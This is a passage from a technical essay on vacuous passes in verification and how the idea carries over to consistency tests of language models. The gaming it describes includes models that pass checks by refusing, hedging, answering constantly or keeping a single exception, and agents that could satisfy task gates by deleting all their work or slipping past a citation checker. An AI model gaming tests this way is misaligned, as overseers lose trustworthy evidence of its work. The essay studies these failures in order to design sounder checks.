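The IBM group's definition doesn't support its claim that vacuous passes *always* point to a real problem. If a server's clients never stop sending requests and the server acknowledges every one, the acknowledgments never stop either. G(F ack) therefore holds, and the test reports that "request" makes no difference, even though nothing is wrong with the server. Similarly, the rule "if both brakes fail, the alarm sounds" passes vacuously for a train whose brakes can't both fail, which is good news provided that the engineer's model of the brakes is right.

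Intel's experience was more mixed than IBM's. Armoni and colleagues found vacuity checks most useful when engineers had simplified a design to make verification feasible and had accidentally removed something important. One alert helped uncover a wrong assumption about the environment that held a signal constant. Other alerts only revealed redundant parts of a specification. Armoni and colleagues let the user decide which alerts to ignore.

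*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examined 113 clauses, each a formal version of a written rule restricting access. A clause passed the soundness check if it didn't block any request that should be granted, so the twelve clauses that blocked no requests passed automatically. One of these restricted registered private receivers, but all 16 private receivers in the data were unregistered.

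The clause translated that rule faithfully and could start to matter as soon as somebody registers, so it isn't exactly a mistake. But an analyst who saw only that the check passed would think the clause was restricting someone. The remedy was to require each clause to cover at least one request, which needed no extra computation.

### Automatic checks on AI agents and software evidence

Language models now write many specifications and proofs, and they can introduce antecedent failure in a new way. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) describes how a model writing a check for a chip can invent a signal that the design doesn't contain. If that signal is in the check's "if" part, it may never switch on, and the verification tool then reports the check as proven. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) also lists vacuous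 passes among the risks of model-written checks.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) applies a test much like the replacement test to mathematics. A program replaces the statement to be proved with a meaningless placeholder and recompiles the proof. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the statement, most likely because its assumptions contradict each other and anything follows from a contradiction. The project added this test after a formal theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals looked faithful when translated back into ordinary mathematics but turned out to have contradictory assumptions. This is good evidence that the problem occurs, but one case isn't enough to tell how often.

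In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) study gates, programs that decide whether an AI agent has finished its task. They call a gate vacuous if it passes when the agent's work is missing or empty. In one task, an agent had to repair financial transactions, and the gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger satisfies both conditions, so the agent could have passed by deleting every transaction.

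Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but its search pattern covered only a list of known law reports. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it with an invented case cited to a report not on the list, it found no citations to check and passed the document.

They found 47 faulty gates or repairs in their own catalogue of 69 tasks and attribute all of them to vacuity, but their breakdown doesn't support that. In two of the 47 cases, the gate rejected good work, and in 11 more it rejected bad work but recorded the rejection as a failure to run. In the remaining 34, the gate accepted bad work, and in 14 of those it still did so after a partial fix.

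After they repaired the gates, none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work got through. But when they froze the gates and damaged the work in new ways, 23.3% got through. The earlier zero mostly reflected how thoroughly they had fixed the faults their first tests could find. Neither figure is much evidence about gates written by other people.

Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, altered the checker itself, a program that lets strangers confirm a developer's published results from a bundle of evidence files. An outside engineer had shown that the checker would accept false results if someone replaced an evidence file with the word "null", because it then had nothing to compare and found no mismatch. After fixing this, Hill deleted the program's 112 refusal statements one at a time and ran all its tests after each deletion. For 75 of the 112, every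 test still passed.

Hill found four more forgeries by hand, one of which is an antecedent failure. The program compared certain identifying stamps only if they were present, so it refused a bundle with wrong stamps but accepted one with no stamps. Changing the program to refuse all four forgeries barely changed the score, which went from 37 of 112 deletions detected to 39 of 119, because the fixes added seven refusals that were mostly untested. Hill then wrote 75 tests, one for each deletion that went unnoticed in the first measurement, and the score rose to 112 of 119.

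In between, Hill's measuring tool briefly reported that the tests detected all 119 deletions. The tests were already failing before any deletion, so the tool counted every deletion as detected.

All of these figures come from one program that Hill wrote and measured, and Hill notes that the study borrows the idea of vacuity without applying the IBM definition. The method deletes existing refusals one at a time, so it can't reveal that a refusal is missing. For example, one of the four forgeries worked by removing a check from the bundle, and the program had no rule requiring that check.

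## Does vacuity detection work when the specification compares several answers?

Engineers designed the replacement test for formulas about one run at a time, while a consistency check compares at least two. The test still works on pairs of answers, and it flags a model that responds in the same empty way to every question. But a model can avoid being flagged with a single exception, so a tester also has to measure how often the model's answers exercise the check.

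We found no published definition of vacuity for hyperproperties in six literature searches. We therefore derived the test for pairs of answers ourselves from the ordinary definition, and the derivation is short enough to check by hand.

### Writing the checks in HyperLTL

HyperLTL, a logic from 2014, extends the temporal logic of the request example so that one formula can mention several runs. *Deciding Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Hahn, 2016) sets out its grammar. A formula begins with quantifiers, where ∀π means "for every run π" and ∃π means "there is a run π". The rest is an ordinary temporal formula in which every label names the run it belongs to, so yes(π) means the reply in run π is yes.

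Suppose a run consists of one question and one reply. The tester labels each run with the question's topic, whether the question is negated, and whether the reply is yes or no. A refusal or a "perhaps" gets neither reply label. The paraphrase check is then

∀π ∀π′. para(π, π′) → same(π, π′)

Here para(π, π′) is shorthand for "the topics match, and both questions are negated or neither is", and same(π, π′) means that the two replies have the same labels. The negation check is

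∀π ∀π′. (neg(π, π′) ∧ commits(π) ∧ commits(π′)) → opposite(π, π′)

where neg(π, π′) means that the topics match and exactly one question is negated, commits(π) means that the reply is yes or no, and opposite(π, π′) means that one reply is yes and the other no. The logic can't work out whether two sentences mean the same thing, so these formulas are only as good as the tester's labels.

Finkbeiner and Hahn write observational determinism, the security rule that the paraphrase check resembles, as

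∀π ∀π′. □(I(π) = I(π′)) → □(O(π) = O(π′))

The box, like G, means "at every step". I and O stand for the inputs and outputs that an outsider can see. A single question and reply fit into one step, so the consistency checks don't need the box, but a check on long conversations would.

Labels in standard HyperLTL are either true or false. *Syntax-Guided Automated Program Repair for Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Hsu et al., 2024) uses a version that also allows arithmetic on values from different runs. This version can express the negation check for forecasts as neg(π, π′) → F(π) + F(π′) = 1.

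### What happens when runs are removed

Removing runs from a system can't break a requirement on every pair of runs, because it only removes pairs. Finkbeiner and Hahn use this to show that if some system satisfies a formula whose quantifiers are all ∀, then a system with a single run satisfies it too.

In a system with only one run, π and π′ refer to the same run, since the formula doesn't require them to differ. A question is a paraphrase of itself and its reply matches itself, so the paraphrase check holds. No question is its own negation, so the antecedent of the negation check is false, and the check holds vacuously.

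Formulas that contain ∃ can behave differently. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three independently of the secret. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, as their security policy requires. If a programmer removes every run except those that output the secret bit, the policy fails. Unlike a requirement that only compares existing runs, it depends on other runs being present.

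A chatbot can't delete a run, because the user chooses the questions. It can only refuse, which leaves the run without a reply label. In the negation check, refusing has the same effect as deleting the run, because the pair no longer meets the "commits" conditions. In the stricter paraphrase check, a model that answers one wording of a question and refuses another fails, because the labels differ. Refusing therefore helps only if the model refuses every wording.

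### The replacement test on pairs of answers

Finkbeiner and Hahn mention self-composition, a standard way to verify formulas about several runs. An engineer combines two copies of the system into one, so that each run of the new system is a pair of runs of the original. A "for every pair" formula then becomes an ordinary formula about single runs, and the engineer can apply the replacement test by replacing one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and checking again.

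In the paraphrase check, para(π, π′) is in the "if" part, so the harder version replaces it with "true":

∀π ∀π′. same(π, π′)

The harder formula requires any two replies to match, whatever the questions. A constant model satisfies it, so it would have passed whichever questions the tester had labelled as paraphrases, and the test flags its pass as vacuous. A model that answers yes to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and no to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" fails the harder formula, so the test doesn't flag it.

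For the negation check, the harder version replaces the conclusion with "false":

∀π ∀π′. ¬(neg(π, π′) ∧ commits(π) ∧ commits(π′))

The negation check requires that the model never commit itself on both a question and its negation. A model that always refuses satisfies it, as does one that always replies "perhaps", so the vacuity test flags both. It also flags a model that answers every positive question and refuses every negated one. That model might be very informative, but the negation check has never tested it. A flag therefore means that passing the check is no evidence of consistency, which is a weaker claim than that the model is uninformative.

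The forecaster that always answers ½ needs a different replacement. Putting "false" for the conclusion gives "no question is the negation of another", which is untrue of any test set with a negated pair, so that replacement doesn't flag the forecaster. Putting "true" for neg(π, π′) gives

∀π ∀π′. F(π) + F(π′) = 1

When π and π′ are the same run, this becomes 2F(π) = 1, so every forecast must be ½ and the test flags only the hedging forecaster. With the tolerance that Paleka and colleagues allow, it would also flag a forecaster whose forecasts all stay between about 0.45 and 0.55.

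| Check | Replacement | Harder requirement | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "true" for the relation | any two replies match | refusing, hedging and constant |
| Negation, yes/no | "false" for the conclusion | no commitment on both a question and its negation | refusing, always "perhaps", and any model that answers at most one question of each pair |
| Negation, probabilities | "true" for the relation | any two forecasts add up to 1 | always ½ |
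| Entailment, probabilities | "true" for the relation | no forecast is higher than any other | every constant forecast |

If the test set includes "and" questions, none of these replacements detects the uniform forecaster, which gives equal probability to every combination of basic events, because its forecasts aren't all equal and not every pair adds up to 1. The replacement test detects answers that don't depend on the question, so it misses this forecaster, whose answers do depend on it.

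Letting π and π′ be the same run can also make a vacuity check misleading. Suppose an engineer checks whether a test set contains any paraphrases by replacing same(π, π′) with "false". The harder formula now means "no question is a paraphrase of another". It fails for every test set because each question is a paraphrase of itself, and the counterexample meant to serve as a witness may be a question paired with itself. The engineer can fix this by recording each question's wording and requiring the two wordings to differ.

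### An automatic repair that produced a constant

Beutner, Hsu and colleagues came across a constant solution while automatically repairing a simplified version of part of a conference-management system. The program showed authors their paper's title and, if the paper had been accepted, its session. It did this even before reviewing was over, which leaked the decision. Their specification required the displayed text to be the same in any two runs where reviewing was unfinished and the titles matched.

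The basic repair tool immediately returned a one-line patch, `decision = "Reject"`. The patched program treats every paper as rejected, so it never displays a session, even after reviewing ends. It satisfies the specification because the displayed text now depends only on the title.

Beutner, Hsu and colleagues explain why hyperproperties make such repairs likely. A requirement on single runs divides them into correct runs, which a repair should preserve, and incorrect ones. A requirement on pairs of runs doesn't determine which run is at fault, so many more repairs are possible. Many of these satisfy the requirement trivially by drastically changing what the program does.

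The replacement test would have caught this patch. Replacing the condition that reviewing is unfinished with "true" gives "whenever the titles match, the displayed text matches". The patched program satisfies this stronger formula, so the condition makes no difference to whether the program passes. A proper repair would fail the stronger formula, because after reviewing ends, an accepted paper and a rejected paper with the same title should produce different displays.

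They addressed this by searching for a series of patches, each preserving more of the original behaviour than the last. The second patch changed the decision to "Reject" only while reviewing was unfinished, and the third did so only if the paper had also been accepted. A stricter rule, that a repair may change only behaviour involved in some violation, would not have helped, because every path through the original program was involved in one and the rule would therefore have permitted any change.

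### What a definition would have to settle

Related research on hyperproperties addresses questions close to vacuity, but not vacuity itself. *Mutation Testing with Hyperproperties* (Fellner, Tabaei Befrouei and Weissenbacher, 2019) uses a hyperproperty to generate tests that distinguish a system from a deliberately altered copy. In one example, the altered copy of a drinks machine refills its tank with one unit of water instead of two. A test that refills the tank and orders two drinks exposes the change, because the second order fails. The paper doesn't examine whether a system passes a hyperproperty for a trivial reason. *Explaining hyperproperty violations* identifies the events that caused a HyperLTL formula to fail, so it doesn't help when the formula passes.

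The simple replacements above each change a part that occurs only once, so a full definition would need more. In the paraphrase check, for instance, the label "yes" occurs once for each run. To find out whether the replies matter at all, an engineer could follow Armoni and colleagues and replace every occurrence of "yes" with the same new label, which may be true or false on each run.

For the same model, the result would depend on whether the tester records the wording of each paraphrase. HyperLTL treats a system as a set of runs, so two runs with identical labels count as one. If the wording isn't recorded, a consistent model's replies to two paraphrases form a single run, the new label has only one value there, and the replies seem not to matter. Recording the wording keeps the two runs separate, so the new label can differ between them and the replies matter.

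Gurfinkel and Chechik found the same weakness in branching-time logic when they split one state into two identical copies. Their solution was to consider every system with equivalent behaviour. That solution might also work here if the definition allowed copies of runs.

### Why one exception is enough to escape

Suppose a model is tested on 10,000 pairs, each a question and its negation, and refuses every question except those in one pair, to which it gives opposite answers. The harder formula, "the model never gives a definite answer to both a question and its negation", is false because of that one pair. The pass therefore counts as non-vacuous, with the pair as its witness, although the model answered no questions in the other 9,999 pairs. On the paraphrase check, vacuity detection also misses a model that says yes to everything except one question and its paraphrases.

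A yes-or-no result suits hardware engineers, who mainly want to know whether anything in the design can trigger the specification, and one witness is enough to show that it can. Someone testing a language model wants to know how much of the score comes from real answers, and one witness gives almost no information about that.

Verification researchers have also found the yes-or-no result too coarse. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* defines degrees of vacuity according to which parts of a formula, separately or together, do not affect the result. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, calls even a causal version of vacuity "an all-or-nothing concept" and describes a measure of how responsible each element is for the result. Neither paper measures how often a system's runs exercise the specification.

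The natural rate is the share of pairs that violate the harder formula. For the negation check, this is the share of negated pairs on which the model commits to an answer both times, which is 1 in 10,000 for the near-refusing model. The conditional violation rate is the number of contradictions divided by the number of committed pairs. For the near-refusing model, this is 0 out of 1, which is weak evidence of consistency.

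The corresponding rate for the paraphrase check is the share of question pairs that get different replies. This rate depends heavily on the questions. If every correct answer is yes, a perfect model and a model that can only say yes both score zero. If half the correct answers are yes and half are no, a perfect model gives different replies to about half of randomly chosen pairs. A tester therefore has to balance the questions before this rate means much, and separately decide how high a rate to require (a coverage condition).

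### What a sample can show

A model checker covers every possible run of a chip design, but testers can only sample a language model's replies, because there are too many possible questions and the same question can get different replies. Finding one committed pair proves that the model doesn't refuse everything, but finding none may only mean that the sample missed them.

Medical researchers use the "rule of three" when an event never occurs in a sample. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if none of *n* trial participants has a suspected side effect, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

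If an event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n*, this is close to the rule's 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With *n* = 300, the exact limit is 0.99%, and the rule gives 1%.

A model that refuses at least one question in each of 300 negated pairs might still commit to an answer on both questions in as many as 1% of all such pairs. Similarly, a model that shows no contradictions in 300 pairs might still contradict itself on 1% of all such pairs. If a model contradicts itself on one pair in a thousand, it has about a 74% chance of showing no contradictions in a test of 300.

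The second bound counts refused pairs as chances to contradict that the model didn't take. To bound the conditional violation rate, *n* has to be the number of committed pairs:

| Committed pairs out of 300 | Contradictions | Upper 95% limit on the conditional violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 0 | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | no limit |

All four models in the table score perfectly on the ordinary check. The sample is compatible with any rate of contradiction by the refusing model in the last row on questions it might later answer.

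*Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* notes that the calculation doesn't depend on what is being counted. It looked for RNA features that occur in liver cancer but not in healthy tissue. Many candidates never appeared in the healthy samples, but under one of the study's criteria, applying the bound reduced the number whose absence had real support from 981 to 8.

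The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent draws with a single fixed probability. Test questions often come from templates, which breaks this assumption. If a tester builds 300 pairs from ten templates and the model treats all pairs from one template alike, the sample is effectively ten observations, and the limit is about 26% instead of 1%. The limit applies only to the kind of question sampled, so 300 pairs about geography give no limit on the rate of contradictions about medicine. An update to the model may also change the probability.

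*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also asks how thorough the methods for detecting the event were. For a consistency test, this means checking the program that classifies the replies. If the program misclassifies a roundabout "yes" as a refusal, it will miss contradictions however large the sample is.

### Looking for trivial solutions before testing a model

A tester can look for some empty passes by examining the specification, without running a language model. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* does this for ordinary temporal logic, treating vacuity as a quality of the specification itself rather than of its relation to a particular system. For hyperproperties, the nearest available method is satisfiability checking, which determines whether any set of runs satisfies a formula. Logicians call such a set a model of the formula, but "example system" avoids confusion with language models.

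Beutner, Carral and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications*, study hyperproperties combined with an ordinary requirement on each run. In their example, each run describes one agent that sends and receives data. The hyperproperty requires that for every agent, some agent receives at a moment when the first is sending. One agent that sends and receives at the same time satisfies this on its own.

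Now suppose we add a simple requirement on single runs, that every agent receives exactly once, sends the data on at the next step, and never sends at any other time. An agent that receives at step 5 sends at step 6, so another agent must receive at step 6 and send at step 7, and so on. The trivial one-agent system no longer works, and neither does any system with finitely many agents.

The same approach shows whether a constant model can pass the yes/no negation check. The tester asks a satisfiability checker for a system that meets four conditions:

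1. Some run asks whether interest rates will rise.
2. Some run asks the negation of that question.
3. Any two replies have the same labels.
4. The negation check holds.

A system that gives two refusals meets all four conditions. If the tester also requires every reply to be yes or no, no system can meet all the conditions, because two yeses or two noes contradict each other. Algebra gives the same result, but a program can also handle long lists of checks that would be tedious to work through by hand.

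The difficulty of the search depends on the kinds of quantifiers and their order. Finkbeiner and Hahn proved that satisfiability is no harder than in ordinary temporal logic when all the quantifiers are the same kind. When every ∃ can come before every ∀, as in the interest-rate example, the problem takes much more computation but remains decidable. When an ∃ has to follow a ∀, no algorithm can decide every case.

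Several programs now do this kind of search. The oldest, EAHyper (2017), handles only the decidable formulas. MGHyper (Finkbeiner, Hahn and Hans, 2018) accepts any HyperLTL formula. It first looks for an example system with one run, then adds runs until it finds a system that satisfies the formula. This order helps when looking for trivial solutions, because the smallest come first. LMHyper, which Beutner, Carral and colleagues built, looks for the largest example system instead, and accepts only formulas that begin with a single ∀ followed by ∃s.

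*Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) introduced a fourth tool, FOLHyper, and compared it with the others. MGHyper solved at least 95% of the paper's random formulas in about a hundredth of a second, mainly because a single run was enough to satisfy most of them. MGHyper found nothing within a minute on formulas written to require at least two different runs, while FOLHyper needed about a fifth of a second. FOLHyper can also prove that no system satisfies a formula, which MGHyper can never do.

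One of Beutner and Finkbeiner's examples has the same weakness as a consistency test with too little variety. It combines a security rule called generalized noninterference with a requirement that the system copy its secret input to the public output. The rule requires that anything a public observer sees be possible under every secret input that the system receives in some run. Both tools showed that some system satisfies the combination, even though the two requirements seem incompatible. If the secret input is the same in every run, the public output is possible under the only secret input that occurs. When Beutner and Finkbeiner also required at least two different secret inputs, FOLHyper proved in a quarter of a second that no system could satisfy the combination.

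These tools work on labelled formulas, so they can show that a specification allows an empty model but not whether a particular language model is one. They also find only the kinds of emptiness that a user specifies. For example, searching for a system whose replies all match would reveal the constant and refusing models, but not the uniform forecaster.

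## What must be added to a consistency specification to exclude uninformative models?

A specification that only forbids clashes between answers also needs a rule that requires the model to commit to answers. Researchers in distributed computing, who study how separate computers coordinate, faced the same problem in the 1980s and solved it by adding one line to a definition.

### The precedent in distributed computing

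Suppose several computers share a database and have to agree on whether to install or discard a transaction, which some of them may be unable to carry out. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) reduces this to a problem about single bits. Each process starts with a 0 or a 1, and all the working processes that reach a decision must choose the same value. Processes that always choose 0 meet this requirement without exchanging a message. If 0 means discard, their database stays consistent because it discards every transaction.

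To exclude this solution, Fischer and colleagues require a protocol to meet two conditions:

1. No reachable state of the system contains two different decisions.
2. For each of the values 0 and 1, some reachable state contains a decision for that value.

Condition 1 is a consistency requirement, and condition 2 is a non-triviality condition. The paper's main theorem, which depends on both, is that no protocol meeting them can guarantee a decision if messages can take arbitrarily long and one process may stop without warning. Without condition 2 the theorem would be false, because a protocol that always chooses 0 satisfies condition 1 and guarantees a decision.

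This condition is very weak, which makes an impossibility proof stronger. It requires both decisions to be possible without specifying when each must occur. If no process fails, a protocol in which every process adopts the opposite of process 1's starting value meets both conditions. The equivalent for a language model would be to require one yes and one no somewhere in the test, which a model can satisfy by answering a single pair out of 10,000.

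Later definitions tie the decision to the starting values. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of requirement a validity property. Under weak validity, if every process works and all start with the same value, they must choose that value. Strong validity also applies when some processes are faulty, as long as the working ones all start with the same value. The protocol that adopts the opposite value fails both.

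Formally, a validity property lists the allowed decisions for each combination of starting values, and it is trivial if one decision is on every list. Similarly, a consistency specification is trivial if every rule allows the same reply whatever the questions are. For example, if the rules only forbid conflicting answers, a model can always reply "I decline".

Excluding the trivial solution also makes the problem harder. Civit and colleagues study networks in which up to *t* processes may behave arbitrarily and messages may be delayed for an unknown time. Processes can always choose a default value without sending any messages, but any non-trivial validity property requires a number of messages that grows at least as fast as *t*². If a third or more of the processes may behave arbitrarily, no protocol can guarantee a non-trivial property.

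Validity is easy to define for processes because their starting values are part of the problem. For a question about interest rates, the counterpart of those values would be the true answer, but testers turned to consistency checks to avoid needing it. The conditions a tester might add to a consistency specification differ mainly in how much of the truth the tester must know.

### Global and conditional violation rates

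The cheapest change is to divide by a different number. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, distinguish two violation rates. Let N be the number of question groups in the test, K the number in which the model's answers make the "if" part of the rule true, and V the number of violations. For a single rule,

global rate = V / N  and  conditional rate = V / K

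The global rate is therefore the conditional rate multiplied by K/N, the share of groups that test the rule. The global rate can fall because the model contradicts itself less often when it commits to an answer, or because it commits less often.

Suppose a test has 100 pairs, each a question and its negation. Model A gives definite answers on 80 pairs and contradicts itself on 4 of them, Model B gives definite answers on 2 pairs and doesn't contradict itself, and Model C refuses every question.

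| Model | Committed pairs | Contradictions | Global rate | Conditional rate | Coverage (K/N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 | 4% | 5% | 80% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0/0 | 0% |

The global rate ranks B and C joint first, ahead of A, which gave 76 consistent pairs of answers. The conditional rate is undefined for C because it is 0/0, but a program that records 0/0 as 0 would put C back in joint first place. B still ranks above A, based on only two pairs. At the usual 95% confidence, those two pairs are compatible with a true contradiction rate of up to 78%, whereas A's 80 pairs rule out rates above about 11%.

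Li and colleagues' results show how far the two rates can diverge. They used BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For example, "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", so the first sentence must contradict the third. They tested BERT against four rules of this kind on 100,000 sets of three sentences, before and after training it further with a penalty for violations.

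| If | Then | Global rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P entails H, H entails Z | P entails Z | 0.7% → 0.2% | 16.0% → 15.1% |
| P entails H, H contradicts Z | P contradicts Z | 1.8% → 0.2% | 49.6% → 46.5% |
| P is neutral to H, H entails Z | P doesn't contradict Z | 1.2% → 0.2% | 9.0% → 1.8% |
| P is neutral to H, H contradicts Z | P doesn't entail Z | 1.0% → 0.1% | 9.3% → 4.8% |

On the second rule, the global rate fell to a ninth of its earlier value, but the model still broke the rule almost half the time when it applied. Dividing the global rate by the conditional rate shows that the "if" part was true in about 3.6% of cases before the training and only about 0.4% afterwards. This needn't be evasion, since Li and colleagues drew the sentences at random from picture captions, and most such sentences really are neutral to each other. But the global rate alone would suggest that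 the model had become much better at this inference.

The conditional rate fell substantially only on the last two rules, where "neutral" satisfies the "then" part. The model also labelled about 84% of the sentence pairs neutral after training, up from 60%, which may explain part of the improvement. The conditional rate excludes passes in which the "if" part is false, but a noncommittal answer in the "then" part can still count as a pass. The negation check avoids this problem if its "if" part requires the model to commit in both answers.

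Pooling the rules also hides differences between them. Across all four, the conditional rate before the extra training was about 15%, although the model broke one rule half the time. It helps to report K for each rule, as *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (Minervini and Riedel, 2018) does. For the rule that contradiction is symmetric, K was between about 172,000 and 178,000 for all three of the paper's models, so readers can fairly compare their violation rates, which ranged from 10% to 46%.

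### A floor on coverage

A coverage condition sets a minimum for K/N. A minimum of 70% reverses the ranking in the example by disqualifying B and C and leaving only A. It also disqualifies a model that always says "perhaps", as long as the tester doesn't count "perhaps" as a commitment. How high the minimum should be depends on how often declining is the right response.

The floor does nothing about a constant "yes", which has 100% coverage and would still pass a test made up only of paraphrases.

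A model can also choose which questions to skip. A may have declined exactly those 20 pairs on which it would have contradicted itself. A tester can allow for this by counting every skipped pair as a violation:

worst-case rate = (V + N − K) / N

This comes to 24% for A, 98% for B and 100% for C, so it ranks the three models sensibly without a floor. Together with the global rate, it also implies that A would have contradicted itself on between 4% and 24% of the pairs if it had answered everything.

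However, a model can do well on all these measures without using any information about the subjects. Suppose Model D answers yes to every question in its plain form and no to every version containing the word "not". It gives definite answers on all 100 pairs and never contradicts itself, so it beats A on every measure so far.

### Requiring answers to differ

A tester often knows that two answers must differ without knowing either of them. The negation check can use this if it requires exactly one yes and one no, instead of merely forbidding two of the same. In symbols, the model must commit itself on both questions and

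f(x) ≠ f(x′)

Under this rule, A passes 76 pairs, B passes 2, and C and the constant "yes" pass none. Each number is 100 minus the model's worst-case rate, because the rule counts refusals and contradictions equally as failures. A model that declined 24 pairs and never contradicted itself would score the same as A. A tester who considers contradictions worse than refusals has to report them separately.

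D passes all 100 pairs because it can use the word "not" to detect where the answers must differ. Questions without such a cue in their wording are harder for it. Suppose eight teams enter a tournament and the tester asks about each in turn, "Will this team win?" Exactly one answer should be yes, but D answers yes all eight times, so it fails.

Requiring a model's answers to vary excludes models whose answers never do, without requiring knowledge of the correct answers. But because the requirement doesn't depend on correctness, it also admits models that choose arbitrarily, such as one that always picks the team that comes first in the alphabet.

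### Measuring information

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. If X is a question drawn at random from the test and Y is the model's answer,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the answers, which measures in bits how hard they are to predict without seeing the question. H(Y | X) measures how hard they are to predict once the question is known. A constant model scores 0 − 0 = 0. A model that flips a coin for each reply scores 1 − 1 = 0, so varied answers alone aren't enough to pass.

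If a model always gives the same reply to the same question, H(Y | X) is 0 and the score is the entropy of its answers. Suppose that the models in the example all do this, that they decline both questions in any pair they skip, and that A answers yes to both questions in two of its four contradictory pairs and no to both in the other two. Then, over the 200 questions, A scores 1.52 bits, D 1 bit, B 0.16 bits and C 0 bits.

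A beats D only because declining counts as a third kind of reply, so a model can raise its score on this measure by refusing an arbitrary fifth of the questions. Leaving out refusals would give B's four answers (two yeses and two noes) the same 1 bit as D's 200, so the measure also needs a coverage floor. D's answers reveal only whether the question contains "not", yet they score 1 bit, the maximum for yes-or-no answers.

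A tester ultimately wants information about the truth. If the true answer to half the plain questions is yes, D's answers carry none. Calculating how much information answers carry directly requires the true answers, but a field called peer prediction has looked for substitutes. It studies how to pay people for honest reports, such as grades for each other's essays, when nobody has an answer key.

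Paying respondents simply for agreeing with each other doesn't work. As *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) notes, people can then get "something for nothing" by always saying "good". In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), the payment for a shared task is reduced according to the two people's reports on different tasks. In its simplest form, the score is

share of agreement on the same question − share of agreement on different questions

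The score is the rate of agreement on shared questions minus the rate on unrelated ones, so two respondents who always say yes score 1 − 1 = 0, and two who flip coins score ½ − ½ = 0. Two who agree on 80% of shared questions and 50% of unrelated ones score 0.3. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) defines a strategy as uninformative if its reports don't depend on what the respondent observed, which includes both the constant and the random answers that score 0 here.

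Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of model *t*'s answer, then estimates it again after seeing model *s*'s answer. The score for *s* is

log Pr(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pr(Aₜ)

If the estimate rises from 50% to 80%, *s* scores 0.68 bits, and if it falls to 20%, *s* scores −1.32 bits. An answer that leaves the estimate unchanged scores zero. Qiu and colleagues found that the method still resisted deception with a weak expert, more than 100 times smaller than the models it scored.

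The theory behind this shows that, if all the models share the same prior probabilities, honest answering is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic and show that a large and varied pool of models can approximately replace it. The 2016 payment scheme also assumes that tasks differ only in what the respondents observe, which is not true of questions in ordinary language. Two copies of D agree on every shared question and on about half of the unrelated ones, so they score about 0.5, the highest possible score when yes and no are equally common.

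Such scores also don't show which answer means what. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) calls a scheme "strong truthful" if only a relabelling shared by both respondents can score as well as the truth. Even under this standard, two models that both swap yes and no would score as well as two honest ones. Models that learned the same mistake from the same websites would also get credit for agreeing on it.

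*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses logical consistency to exclude uninformative labels. Its method searches for a set of labels in which a model can predict each label from all the others. Giving everything the same label would score well on that measure, so the method also penalizes logical inconsistencies. Whether the penalty excludes uniform labels depends on the consistency rules. For instance, a rule that two conflicting answers can't both be correct still permits labelling every answer incorrect.

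### The invented-world model

Now suppose that Model W answers every question according to a detailed, made-up world in which Sydney is the capital of Australia, the central bank raised rates in March and the smallest team won the tournament. W never contradicts itself, and its answers vary with the question as logic requires. When asked about each team in turn whether it won, W says yes for exactly one.

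Like the uniform forecaster, W passes every sound consistency check, because its answers could all have been true together. It also meets a coverage floor and a required difference. A tester who doesn't know the facts cannot rule out that W's world is the real one.

Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, made the same argument against some philosophers who held that a statement is true if it fits with the other statements we accept. He replied that they would have to believe any fairy story without contradictions as firmly as a chemistry textbook. If the story clashes with the textbook, the storyteller can move it to a distant star that nobody can observe, or insist that the textbook be rewritten. Schlick concluded that truth requires, in addition to coherence, agreement with a special class of statements that come from observation.

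Schlick also explained why the coherence view had seemed plausible. Its defenders took all their examples from science, where the statements come from experience, so the ones that fit together tend to be true. Something similar may explain why more consistent language models are often more accurate, since they all learned from text that people wrote about the real world.

Model A's results show that consistency tells us little about whether answers are true. When A answers yes to a question and no to its negation, both answers are right or both are wrong, whereas if it answers yes to both, exactly one is right. We can therefore be sure of only four right answers, all in pairs where A contradicted itself. If refusals count as wrong, its accuracy over the 200 questions could be anywhere from 2% to 78%.

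### Known answers and proper scores

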